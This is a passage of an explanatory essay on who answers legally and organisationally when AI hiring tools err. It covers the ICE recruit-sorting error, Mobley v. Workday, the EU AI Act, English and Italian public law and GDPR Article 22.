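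Some critics share Green's doubts but still want a person to check. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls human oversight a necessary safeguard, but finds that current rules make poor assumptions about human judgement. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and looks for institutional arrangements to make them more effective. Green doesn't propose removing overseers either, and he mentions promising methods, such as asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green and these critics disagree mainly about whether an agency may assume that oversight works until someone shows otherwise. Given the evidence from recruitment, Green is right that the agency should first have to show that oversight works.

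His claim that these policies reduce scrutiny is less well supported, because it rests on examples rather than a comparison of agencies with and without such rules. He also argues that better oversight would do harm by making unjust tools harder to oppose. That may be true of facial recognition, which its critics would reject even if it were accurate. The argument is weaker for appointments, because most people accept that someone has to choose among the candidates and object mainly to bad choices. It would also be difficult to require private employers to get public approval for each tool. A body that makes two appointments a year could not run its own experiments, but it could ask the supplier for evidence from a similar organisation.

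### The supplier

Suppliers are better placed than their customers to notice faults because they handle far more applications. Suppose a fault affects one CV in 500. An employer with 400 applicants would probably see it once or not at all, and would have no reason to suspect a pattern. A supplier that processes two million CVs a year would have 4,000 cases to find. The supplier also knows when it changes the software. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that providers keep changing their models after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one in use a week later. The city could not have known that a new version had begun to misread dates.

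There is good reason to hold suppliers responsible for faults that only they could find, whether or not they looked for them. If they were responsible only for the faults they had found, they would have an incentive not to test.

But "the supplier" is often more than one company. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the firm that builds a model from the integrator that adds the instructions and the interface. Talenteria, for example, built its recruitment platform on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could test whether its model reads dates correctly but would not know how Talenteria turns a candidate's fit into a score, and Talenteria cannot retrain the model. Neither company decides how long a customer's staff spend on each file. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the European Union's AI law relies on providers to make users aware of automation bias, and so pays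 too little attention to the design and working conditions that help to cause it.

Customers can also ask suppliers for evidence of how well their tools perform, but customers often seem not to have it. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* examined an earlier list of AI uses at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department had developed only 5% of them entirely by itself, and 16% of those from contractors came with information about the models' performance. An agency that buys a tool without this information cannot fairly say that it relied on the supplier's testing.

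### What each could know and control

In the bridge engineer's case, dividing responsibility by knowledge and control works better than placing it all on one party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers one way to do this, with separate questions for four stages. Was the prediction accurate and fair? Did the recommendation rest on proper grounds? Did the person who adopted it use judgement, and could they have overridden it in practice? Did whoever carried out the decision have the authority to do so, and can anyone undo it? In this case, the supplier would answer for the prediction and share responsibility for the recommendation with the city, which configured the tool. The official and the head of personnel would answer together for adopting the recommendation.

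The book adds that when someone adopts a recommendation without exercising judgement, whoever answers for the recommendation also answers for the decision. This is a sensible warning to suppliers and to the departments that configure their tools, but it does not excuse an official who had plenty of time to check the recommendation and did not bother.

When parties share responsibility, each can spend months arguing about its share. An outsider cannot settle the argument because the organisation and its supplier hold the evidence about who knew what. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that many studies call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. They also report that organisations using language models routinely have no named person who answers for the result.

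An organisation can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who will answer for its appointments. The city could name one senior person who must answer any complaint about an appointment, whatever the cause, and then work out with its staff and supplier who was at fault. The candidate would not have to find out which company misread a date. The organisation should answer first because it chose everyone else involved, including the supplier.

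### The immigration recruits

When no such person comes forward, the public may learn little, as a case from the United States shows. In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency within DHS, had orders to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers needed only four weeks of online training. The rest had to attend an academy in Georgia for an eight-week course that included immigration law and gun handling.

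According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), ICE used an AI tool to sort recruits into two groups by their CVs. Two law enforcement officials, who spoke anonymously, said the tool flagged anyone whose CV contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The tool flagged most of the new applicants, many of whom had never worked for a police force. The tool's sorting determined which training course people took, not whether ICE hired them. As a result, some recruits went to field offices without the proper training.

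As far as anyone has reported, ICE set the task. No account names the official who decided to sort recruits this way or the person who wrote the rule or instruction.

Nobody has said publicly whether ICE or a supplier tested the tool on real CVs before the hiring began. A small check would probably have revealed the error. If only one in ten of the flagged applicants had lacked police experience, a random sample of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. Someone reading the sampled CVs would have seen that a compliance officer was not a police officer.

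The officials told NBC News that the tool was at first the mechanism for sorting CVs. Recruits then went to field offices, so any human check before then had missed the error.

Someone noticed the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge, and ICE began to review new recruits' CVs by hand. The reports do not identify who noticed it or how.

After the two officials told NBC News about the error in January 2026, a DHS spokesperson responded publicly, calling it a "technological snag" that the department had quickly fixed. The spokesperson said it had affected about 200 hires, who then went to the academy for full training, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training and credentials. NBC's sources thought the recruits had probably received further training in the field offices. But The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field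 without proper training* reports that the officials did not know how many recruits it had affected, and that it was unclear how many of those had been sent out to begin making arrests.

It is also unclear what the tool was. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026), a public record of the case, lists both the technology and its developer as unknown. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's official list of AI uses included a CV screener that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. ICE began using it in January 2026, before pre-deployment testing was finished. FedScoop could not tell whether it was the same tool. The start date, months after the error, suggests that it was not, but the list's dates are not reliable. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports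 that a translation tool had been in use for about a year before the list showed it as deployed. ICE had retired the CV screener by July 2026.

The type of tool affects who should answer. A simple keyword search would treat every "officer" as a police officer, but it would be surprising if a recent language model with a clear instruction made that mistake. If the tool was a keyword search, the first person to ask is whoever chose the keyword. If it was a language model, the fault could lie in the instruction, the model or the supplier's software, and only the agency and its supplier could find out which.

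Whatever the tool was, the agency's leaders had more control over the outcome than the staff who processed the recruits, because the leaders set the pace and could have ordered a check. Other evidence suggests that speed was a wider problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026) reports that the head of ICE's vetting unit complained in August 2025 about background checks, not this tool. "We chose as an agency to be more convenient rather than thorough," he said. He then spent ten months on leave over unspecified allegations of misconduct and, by his account, returned with no finding against him. ICE says it vets applicants properly. But ABC News' *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general concluded in December 2026 that ICE had hired and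 trained officers too quickly.

An employee who expects such treatment is less likely to report a fault in a recruitment tool. "A technological snag" is also a poor answer by Bovens's standard, because it describes the event but doesn't explain why anyone relied on the tool or who decided it was ready.

### Matching errors to the people who should explain them

The party that could most easily have prevented an error can often, but not always, explain it best. A single bad appointment may involve several errors. The bridge engineer's case combined a misreading with an unexamined approval, and the ICE case may have combined a wrong criterion or a misreading with an unsuitable tool.

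| Type of error | Example | Best placed to prevent it | Best placed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong criteria | The scoring guide rewards something the job does not need | The panel or manager who approves the criteria before anyone applies | The same people, with whoever wrote the instruction to the model |
| Wrong data | The tool scores an old CV, or a file that lost half its text in conversion | The department that collects and loads the files | That department, or the supplier if its software damaged the file |
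| Misreading | The model takes a compliance officer for a police officer | The supplier for general faults; the organisation for faults that a sample of its own files would reveal | The supplier for the cause; the organisation for why its checks missed it |
| Unexamined approval | An official signs without opening the CV | The manager who sets the workload, and the official if there was time to look | The official first, then the manager |
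| Unsuitable tool | An organisation uses a keyword search to judge experience | The senior person who authorised the tool | The same person, with the supplier answering for what it promised |

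## Who is legally liable: the employer, the supplier or the official?

A mistaken rejection is usually lawful. Private employers may generally turn people down for poor reasons, such as a model scoring a good applicant at 68 when the pass mark is 70. The applicant has a claim only if the law forbids the reason, such as race, sex, age or disability, or if someone broke a specific rule, such as one on the use of personal data. Many of the errors researchers find in models would therefore never lead to a lawsuit.

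A candidate with a claim can nearly always bring it against the employer. American courts are now deciding whether the supplier can be liable as well.

### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. All of them turned him down, one less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Workday's tools use AI to compare applications with job postings, but they may not involve a language model.

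US federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this definition could cover a software supplier. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability by delegating their traditional functions, which include rejecting applicants or moving them on to interview. If Workday's customers had delegated that function to its software, as Mobley alleged, Workday was their agent and could be liable in its own right.

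At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyers to imagine that a supplier knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't know. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer must know about the screening to be sued for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the supplier was liable as an agent. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and she thought Congress had closed it by including agents in the definition of an employer.

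Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth, because that software only carries out the employer's own rule.

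One objection to the ruling is that an agent normally acts under the control of whoever it works for, and an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring, let alone direct it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling by arguing that employers keep a right of control because they can reconfigure the software, switch features off, override results or end the contract. But customers can do most of this with any software, so the right of control alone would not distinguish Workday from the spreadsheet's maker. Lin's distinction is more persuasive because it depends on whether the employer has handed over part of the choice.

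Workday also argued that it does not recommend anyone, saying that its AI cannot reject applicants without some participation by the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Lin replied that a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting people automatically. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit with the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and she said that someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. At least at this early stage of a case, a supplier can face the claim even if its customers' staff make the final decision.

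Chang would make the supplier's liability depend on what the employer's staff do with the grade. The supplier is an agent if they almost never override it, because the recommendation then has the weight of a decision, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. This test is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because a low override rate, like the 100% acceptance rate for judicial appointments in England and Wales, does not show whether anyone examined the recommendations. The test could also make a supplier liable to one customer's applicants and not to another's, depending on working habits that the supplier never sees.

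Whether the supplier of a language model is liable depends largely on who turned the model into a hiring tool. Chang argues that a company that publishes a model for others to run is not an agent of the employers who run it, because no employer has delegated anything to it. The same reasoning would probably protect the developer of a general chatbot if a recruiter pasted CVs into it and asked for a ranking, leaving the employer as the only defendant. A firm such as Talenteria seems closer to Workday's position because it sells a finished screening product.

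### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

Mobley's remaining federal claims are about disparate impact, which means that a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 applicants under 40, and 140 of 1,000 who are older. The pass rates are 20% and 14%, a ratio of 0.7. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. With the same two pass rates but only 100 applicants in each group, chance could easily explain the gap. Someone who has applied to many employers, each with a small pool of applicants, therefore has good reason to want a joint case.

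In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claims, which allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) points out that the standard for such approval is low. In July 2025 she extended the collective to cover two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. More than 15,000 people have joined.

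In March 2026, Lin let the age claims continue but dismissed claims under California law and a disability claim, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and in June she allowed the dismissed claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability, so a supplier there is directly liable for its own part in the hiring. She also held that the California claims could cover tools that Workday designs and runs from its headquarters in the state, even when the applicant lives elsewhere.

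All these rulings concern whether the plaintiffs may bring their claims, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. To win on age, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between age groups, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Workday disputed each step in two filings on 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. The plaintiffs also want to represent much larger classes of applicants on race, sex, age and disability,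 which Workday opposes.

Workday's best points are about evidence. The data the parties exchanged contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and according to Workday the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation dates might stand in for age, as they did when a court had to identify older applicants in a case against Google, but somebody would still have to do the analysis. Workday's weaker argument is that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this comparison cannot show whether the rates differ by age. For the same reason, a long run of rejections is poor proof that software caused them.

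The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, the theory that a supplier can be an agent would survive, and members could still sue individually, though few would find it worth the cost. The age claims face a separate risk on appeal, because Workday argues that federal age law allows disparate-impact claims only from employees, not from job applicants. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have taken that view, but Lin has not.

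### Eightfold: is a candidate's score a consumer report?

The applicants in a second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, do not need to prove discrimination. They sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, in a California state court in January 2026. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit records, and on a similar California statute. The federal act also covers reports about people's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies for employment decisions, which is why it applies to background checks.

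If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain one, and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give that person a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute errors, which the reporting company has to investigate. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold produced profiles and scores without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and a missing notice is much easier to prove than a disparity between age groups.

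Chang suggests that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations for a recruiter to review, which makes it harder to describe as the employer's agent. But the act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A supplier that adds material from outside the application resembles a background-check company, while one that processes only what the applicant sent to the employer can argue that the employer is analysing its own files with rented software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the act, said in 2024 that algorithmic hiring scores could be consumer reports, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the question as one being tested in the case.

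A victory for the applicants would help most with factual errors. Someone whose profile wrongly listed their licence as expired could prove that it was current. A score of 2 out of 5 is harder to dispute, because it may contain no fact to correct.

### Federal and state law move apart

Under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination in employment, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants may still win if they identify an equally useful alternative that does less harm and the employer refuses to adopt it. Congress added these rules to the statute in 1991 and has not repealed them.

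The Trump administration has stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI in hiring. An executive order in April told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and Mills reports that a federal memo of June 2026 went further, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII itself. Private applicants can still sue, but they must now fund the case and gather the statistics themselves. Chang argues that the Mobley theory still holds without the EEOC's guidance because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute, which courts read in its ordinary common-law sense.

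Older Supreme Court decisions also limit the protection that a human panel gives an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the court held that a discriminatory stage in a selection process is unlawful even if the final results are balanced. An employer whose model disproportionately screens out Black applicants can't defend itself by showing that its panel then appointed a fair share of those who remained. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the court held that a biased subordinate's act can still be a cause of the final decision even when a manager exercises their own judgement. Chang applies the same reasoning to a biased recommendation that a recruiter approves.

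Several states have also added rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's October 2025 regulations define an agent as anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated system. This definition is close to Lin's reasoning. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but the state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective.

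Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has provided that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. That defence probably never worked, since federal courts already refused to let employers escape liability by delegating decisions, although Mills presents the rule as a bold step. Another provision, which lets the state's human rights commission consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, may change more in practice. The law also requires employers to give applicants fuller notice from October 2027.

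Colorado's law has been the least settled. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The replacement dropped the reasonable-care standard, although Mills attributes the standard to it. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure. Employers must tell applicants when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation still has to use ordinary discrimination law.

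### The EU AI Act: provider and deployer

American law is mostly enforced when someone sues. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties in advance on companies that supply "high-risk" systems and organisations that use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and selecting people, such as by filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and making decisions on promotion and dismissal. The reasons given in the preamble are that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The list plainly covers a public employer hiring staff. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that suggests arbitrators, because they are rarely employees, although the same heading in the act mentions access to self-employment.

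The act divides the work roughly as follows:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, examine the training data for bias, test accuracy, write technical documentation and instructions | Inform affected workers and their representatives; a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the data it enters are relevant, report serious problems |
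| Towards candidates | Few direct duties | Tell them that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them |

Both also have duties to keep logs, and candidates have a limited right to an explanation.

An employer can unintentionally become a provider. If it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk, the provider's duties pass to the employer. A personnel department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may have done this, and few such departments could write the required technical documentation. Under American agency law, the same employer would probably be the sole defendant, so in both legal systems an employer that sets up its own tool bears the most responsibility.

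Some systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do not materially influence the decision. The act lists four kinds: systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or carry out a preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into one file format should qualify. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and under EU law profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. A tool that scores or ranks candidates will therefore almost always be high-risk, even if its supplier calls the ranking preparatory.

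Summaries are harder to classify. Shortening every interview to one page may be preparatory work, but a program that highlights "limited leadership experience" has begun to evaluate the candidate. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, so a regulator can ask for them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since February 2025 the act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets the workplace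 to include job interviews.

A company that breaks the EU's high-risk AI rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money goes to the state, not to the rejected candidate. For compensation, the candidate must use national equality law, normally against the employer. That law already forbids indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Once the candidate establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job.

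### What a contract can and cannot shift

Employers and suppliers usually agree between themselves who will bear the cost of a claim, typically through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to reimburse the other for certain losses. Suppose an employer pays €500,000 to settle a discrimination claim caused by a fault in the software. If the contract caps the supplier's indemnity at a year's fees, €60,000, the employer bears the other €440,000. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the employer may bear the full €500,000.

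The candidate did not sign this contract and is not bound by it, so it only determines what happens between the employer and the supplier after one of them has paid. An employer can't answer a discrimination claim by showing that its supplier promised to pay. A supplier that is an agent can't avoid liability by calling itself an independent contractor, since Chang notes that such labels are not decisive under the common law.

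Chang thinks this arrangement answers the complaint that liability would severely harm software suppliers, because staffing agencies have had similar liability for decades and the parties can negotiate how to divide the risk. That is reasonable for a bank with its own lawyers, but a small charity that accepts standard terms online cannot negotiate, and those terms may exclude nearly all of the supplier's liability to it. The supplier's direct liability to applicants matters more for such an employer, because no contract between the supplier and the employer can remove it.

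The bridge engineer's case shows why other contract terms may be more useful than an indemnity. If a bridge failed and injured a driver, the driver might sue the city for negligent hiring, which many US states recognise when an employer should have known that someone was unfit. The expired licence was on the CV, so the city would struggle to argue that it could not have known. An indemnity might recover some of what the city had to pay, but a term requiring the supplier to test each new version and warn customers before releasing it might have prevented the appointment.

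### Officials and public appointments

The official who signs is rarely personally liable. In 1993, the federal appeals court for the western United States, where Mobley's case is being heard, held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII or federal age law. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to protect people with limited resources, and that an employer facing damages would soon correct its staff's conduct. Lin found that neither reason applies to a large supplier. British law is stricter on individuals. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates at work can be liable alongside the employer, but has a defence if the employer said the act was lawful and it was reasonable to believe this. An official whose department had approved a screening tool might rely on that defence.

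Public bodies may also have to pay compensation under discrimination law. But many challenges to public appointments are about whether the authority acted lawfully, and the usual remedy is a new decision rather than compensation. In England and Wales, a court that finds an appointment decision unlawful can quash it, which cancels its legal effect, and send it back to the authority to decide again. The court does not choose the candidate itself, and it normally awards no damages unless the authority has also committed another legal wrong, such as discrimination. A wronged candidate therefore gets another chance at the post but may still lose in a fair process. Similarly, when a US federal agency violates a veteran's hiring rights, the Merit Systems Protection Board can order the agency to reconstruct the selection.

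Redoing the decision works quite well when a model has made an error, because the authority can run the process again without the faulty score. It works less well once the successful candidate has taken up the post and made decisions that other people have relied on. In a 2022 case that involved no software, the English High Court declared that the health secretary had failed to comply with his duty to consider equality when he appointed Dido Harding and Mike Coupe to senior posts in the government's pandemic response. Both had already left, so the declaration did not change who held the jobs.

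A court may also refuse to quash a decision if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. A public body that used a flawed model could argue that its panel would have rejected the candidate anyway. That argument is plausible if the panel graded the candidate before seeing the model's score, and much less so if the model rejected the application before anyone on the panel read it.

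## How much must a person do for the decision to count as theirs?

An employer is liable for a discriminatory rejection whether a person or a model chose it, but other laws depend on who made the decision. An official with a legal power to appoint people may not give that power away, and European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as human, and their tests differ. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, a model shortlists 40 people, a panel reads those 40 files and nobody reads the other 360. The panel has plainly chosen whom to appoint, but it is much less clear who rejected the applicants whose files nobody read.

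### Taking advice without giving away the decision

In English public law, an authority to which Parliament gives a power must normally use that power itself. It can take advice from anyone, and a minister can leave the work to civil servants because the courts treat their acts as the minister's own. But an outside adviser must not make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland because the agriculture minister objected, and his policy was to refuse whenever that happened. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could have given the objection great weight, but he had treated it as conclusive, so his colleague had in effect made the decision. A public body that turns down everyone whom a model scores below 70 would be open to the same challenge.

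A related rule forbids an authority to "fetter" its discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Having a policy is lawful. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and officials refused it a grant under a policy that excluded items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the officials had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A pass mark is therefore probably lawful if the authority is willing to make exceptions. But a candidate who doesn't know that a model scored the application can't point out that the model misread it, so the authority may have to look for the exceptions itself.

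Australian judges have also asked whether anybody thought about the matter at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to offer a taxpayer relief from interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said the letter had been a mistake. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer could not rely on it. If a court applied this reasoning to an offer of appointment that software had sent by itself, the successful candidate would lose out because they could not rely on the offer.

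An official may be free to disagree with a model but know too little about it to do so sensibly. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older English rule covers this problem. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive ones. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq would extend this duty to the software, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should find out whether the tool suits the task and how reliable it is, as well as checking the facts of the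 case.

This extension is sensible because many of a model's errors do not show in a single file, but it may not demand much. Huq explains that the authority chooses how far to inquire, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested that courts review decisions more closely where AI puts important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, since the more an authority relies on a tool, the more central information about that tool becomes to a rational decision. That may be right in principle, but a department that held a favourable test report from the supplier would probably meet the standard, even if the supplier had tested the tool on quite different jobs.

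### The Italian teachers

Italian courts applied similar ideas to software that decided where teachers would work. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm with fixed rules, not a language model, to place newly hired and transferring teachers. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while people ranked below them got the posts they wanted. The main objection to such a system, according to Nicotra and Varone (2019), is that a procedure's size and complexity may not justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases.

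The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more accepting of algorithms. *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019) discusses its first ruling on the issue, from April 2019. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form, so the people affected must be able to know its rule and judges must be able to review it. Officials use their discretion when they write the rule, which must settle every possible case in advance, however unlikely, so that the computer has no discretion. According to the law journal MediaLaws, this ruling and two others from 2019 reversed earlier case law and accepted algorithms as particularly useful for serial, standardised procedures.

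In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Council of State accepted that software could help with discretionary decisions too, and set three conditions. People must be able to find out that an authority is using an algorithm and understand its logic. The process must include a human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The algorithm must not discriminate. The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts.

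The April ruling is a poor fit for language models. A rule for placing teachers by rank and preference can determine nearly every outcome before the software runs, but an instruction to rate "strategic judgement" from 1 to 10 determines hardly any. An official who wrote that instruction has not yet decided anything about a particular candidate, so the human contribution has to come after the model's recommendation. The December ruling requires a human contribution "capable" of refuting the result, but leaves open whether an official must examine every case.

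Italy's AI law of 2025 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the measure. Alberti argues in *Il procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* that the natural safeguard is the official whom Italian law already makes responsible for each procedure. But not every candidate can rely on the Council of State's principles. Marongiu reports in *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* that a Rome court classed the software that assigns supply teachers as a private-law act, because the ministry was acting as an employer. Challenges to it therefore go to the ordinary courts.

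### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, binds private employers as well as public bodies. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), EU regulators read the article as banning such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

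The regulators' guidelines of 2017 apply the contract exception to recruitment. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist. Four hundred applications would hardly justify this. An employer that uses the exception must still let applicants obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

Article 22 still applies if a person approves every score without thinking. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data.

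The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to explain a calculation it did not know, while the agency that knew it would not have to explain it. Judge Lin saw a similar gap in the Workday case, where nobody would have been liable for a fault that only the supplier knew about.

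Not every score is a decision under this ruling. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court set no percentage, and the finding concerned only low scores. Recruitment often works the same way. A low score usually ends the application, while a high score sends it to the panel, which may still reject it. In the 400-applicant example, one process could therefore contain 40 human decisions and 360 automated ones.

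The ruling may also apply to companies that sell candidate scores to many employers. But SCHUFA decides for itself how to use people's data, while many hiring suppliers process data on an employer's instructions. In those cases, the employer would have to comply.

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), says that 171 French drivers had complained and that the suspensions took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. The case concerned people who already had work, but the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced on 11 November 2026 that its joint enforcement action for 2027 would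 examine automated screening of job candidates.

Article 22 still applies as before, but it could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, separate from those that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the GDPR amendments would have moved Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments dropped that change from a draft of their first compromise. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

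### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

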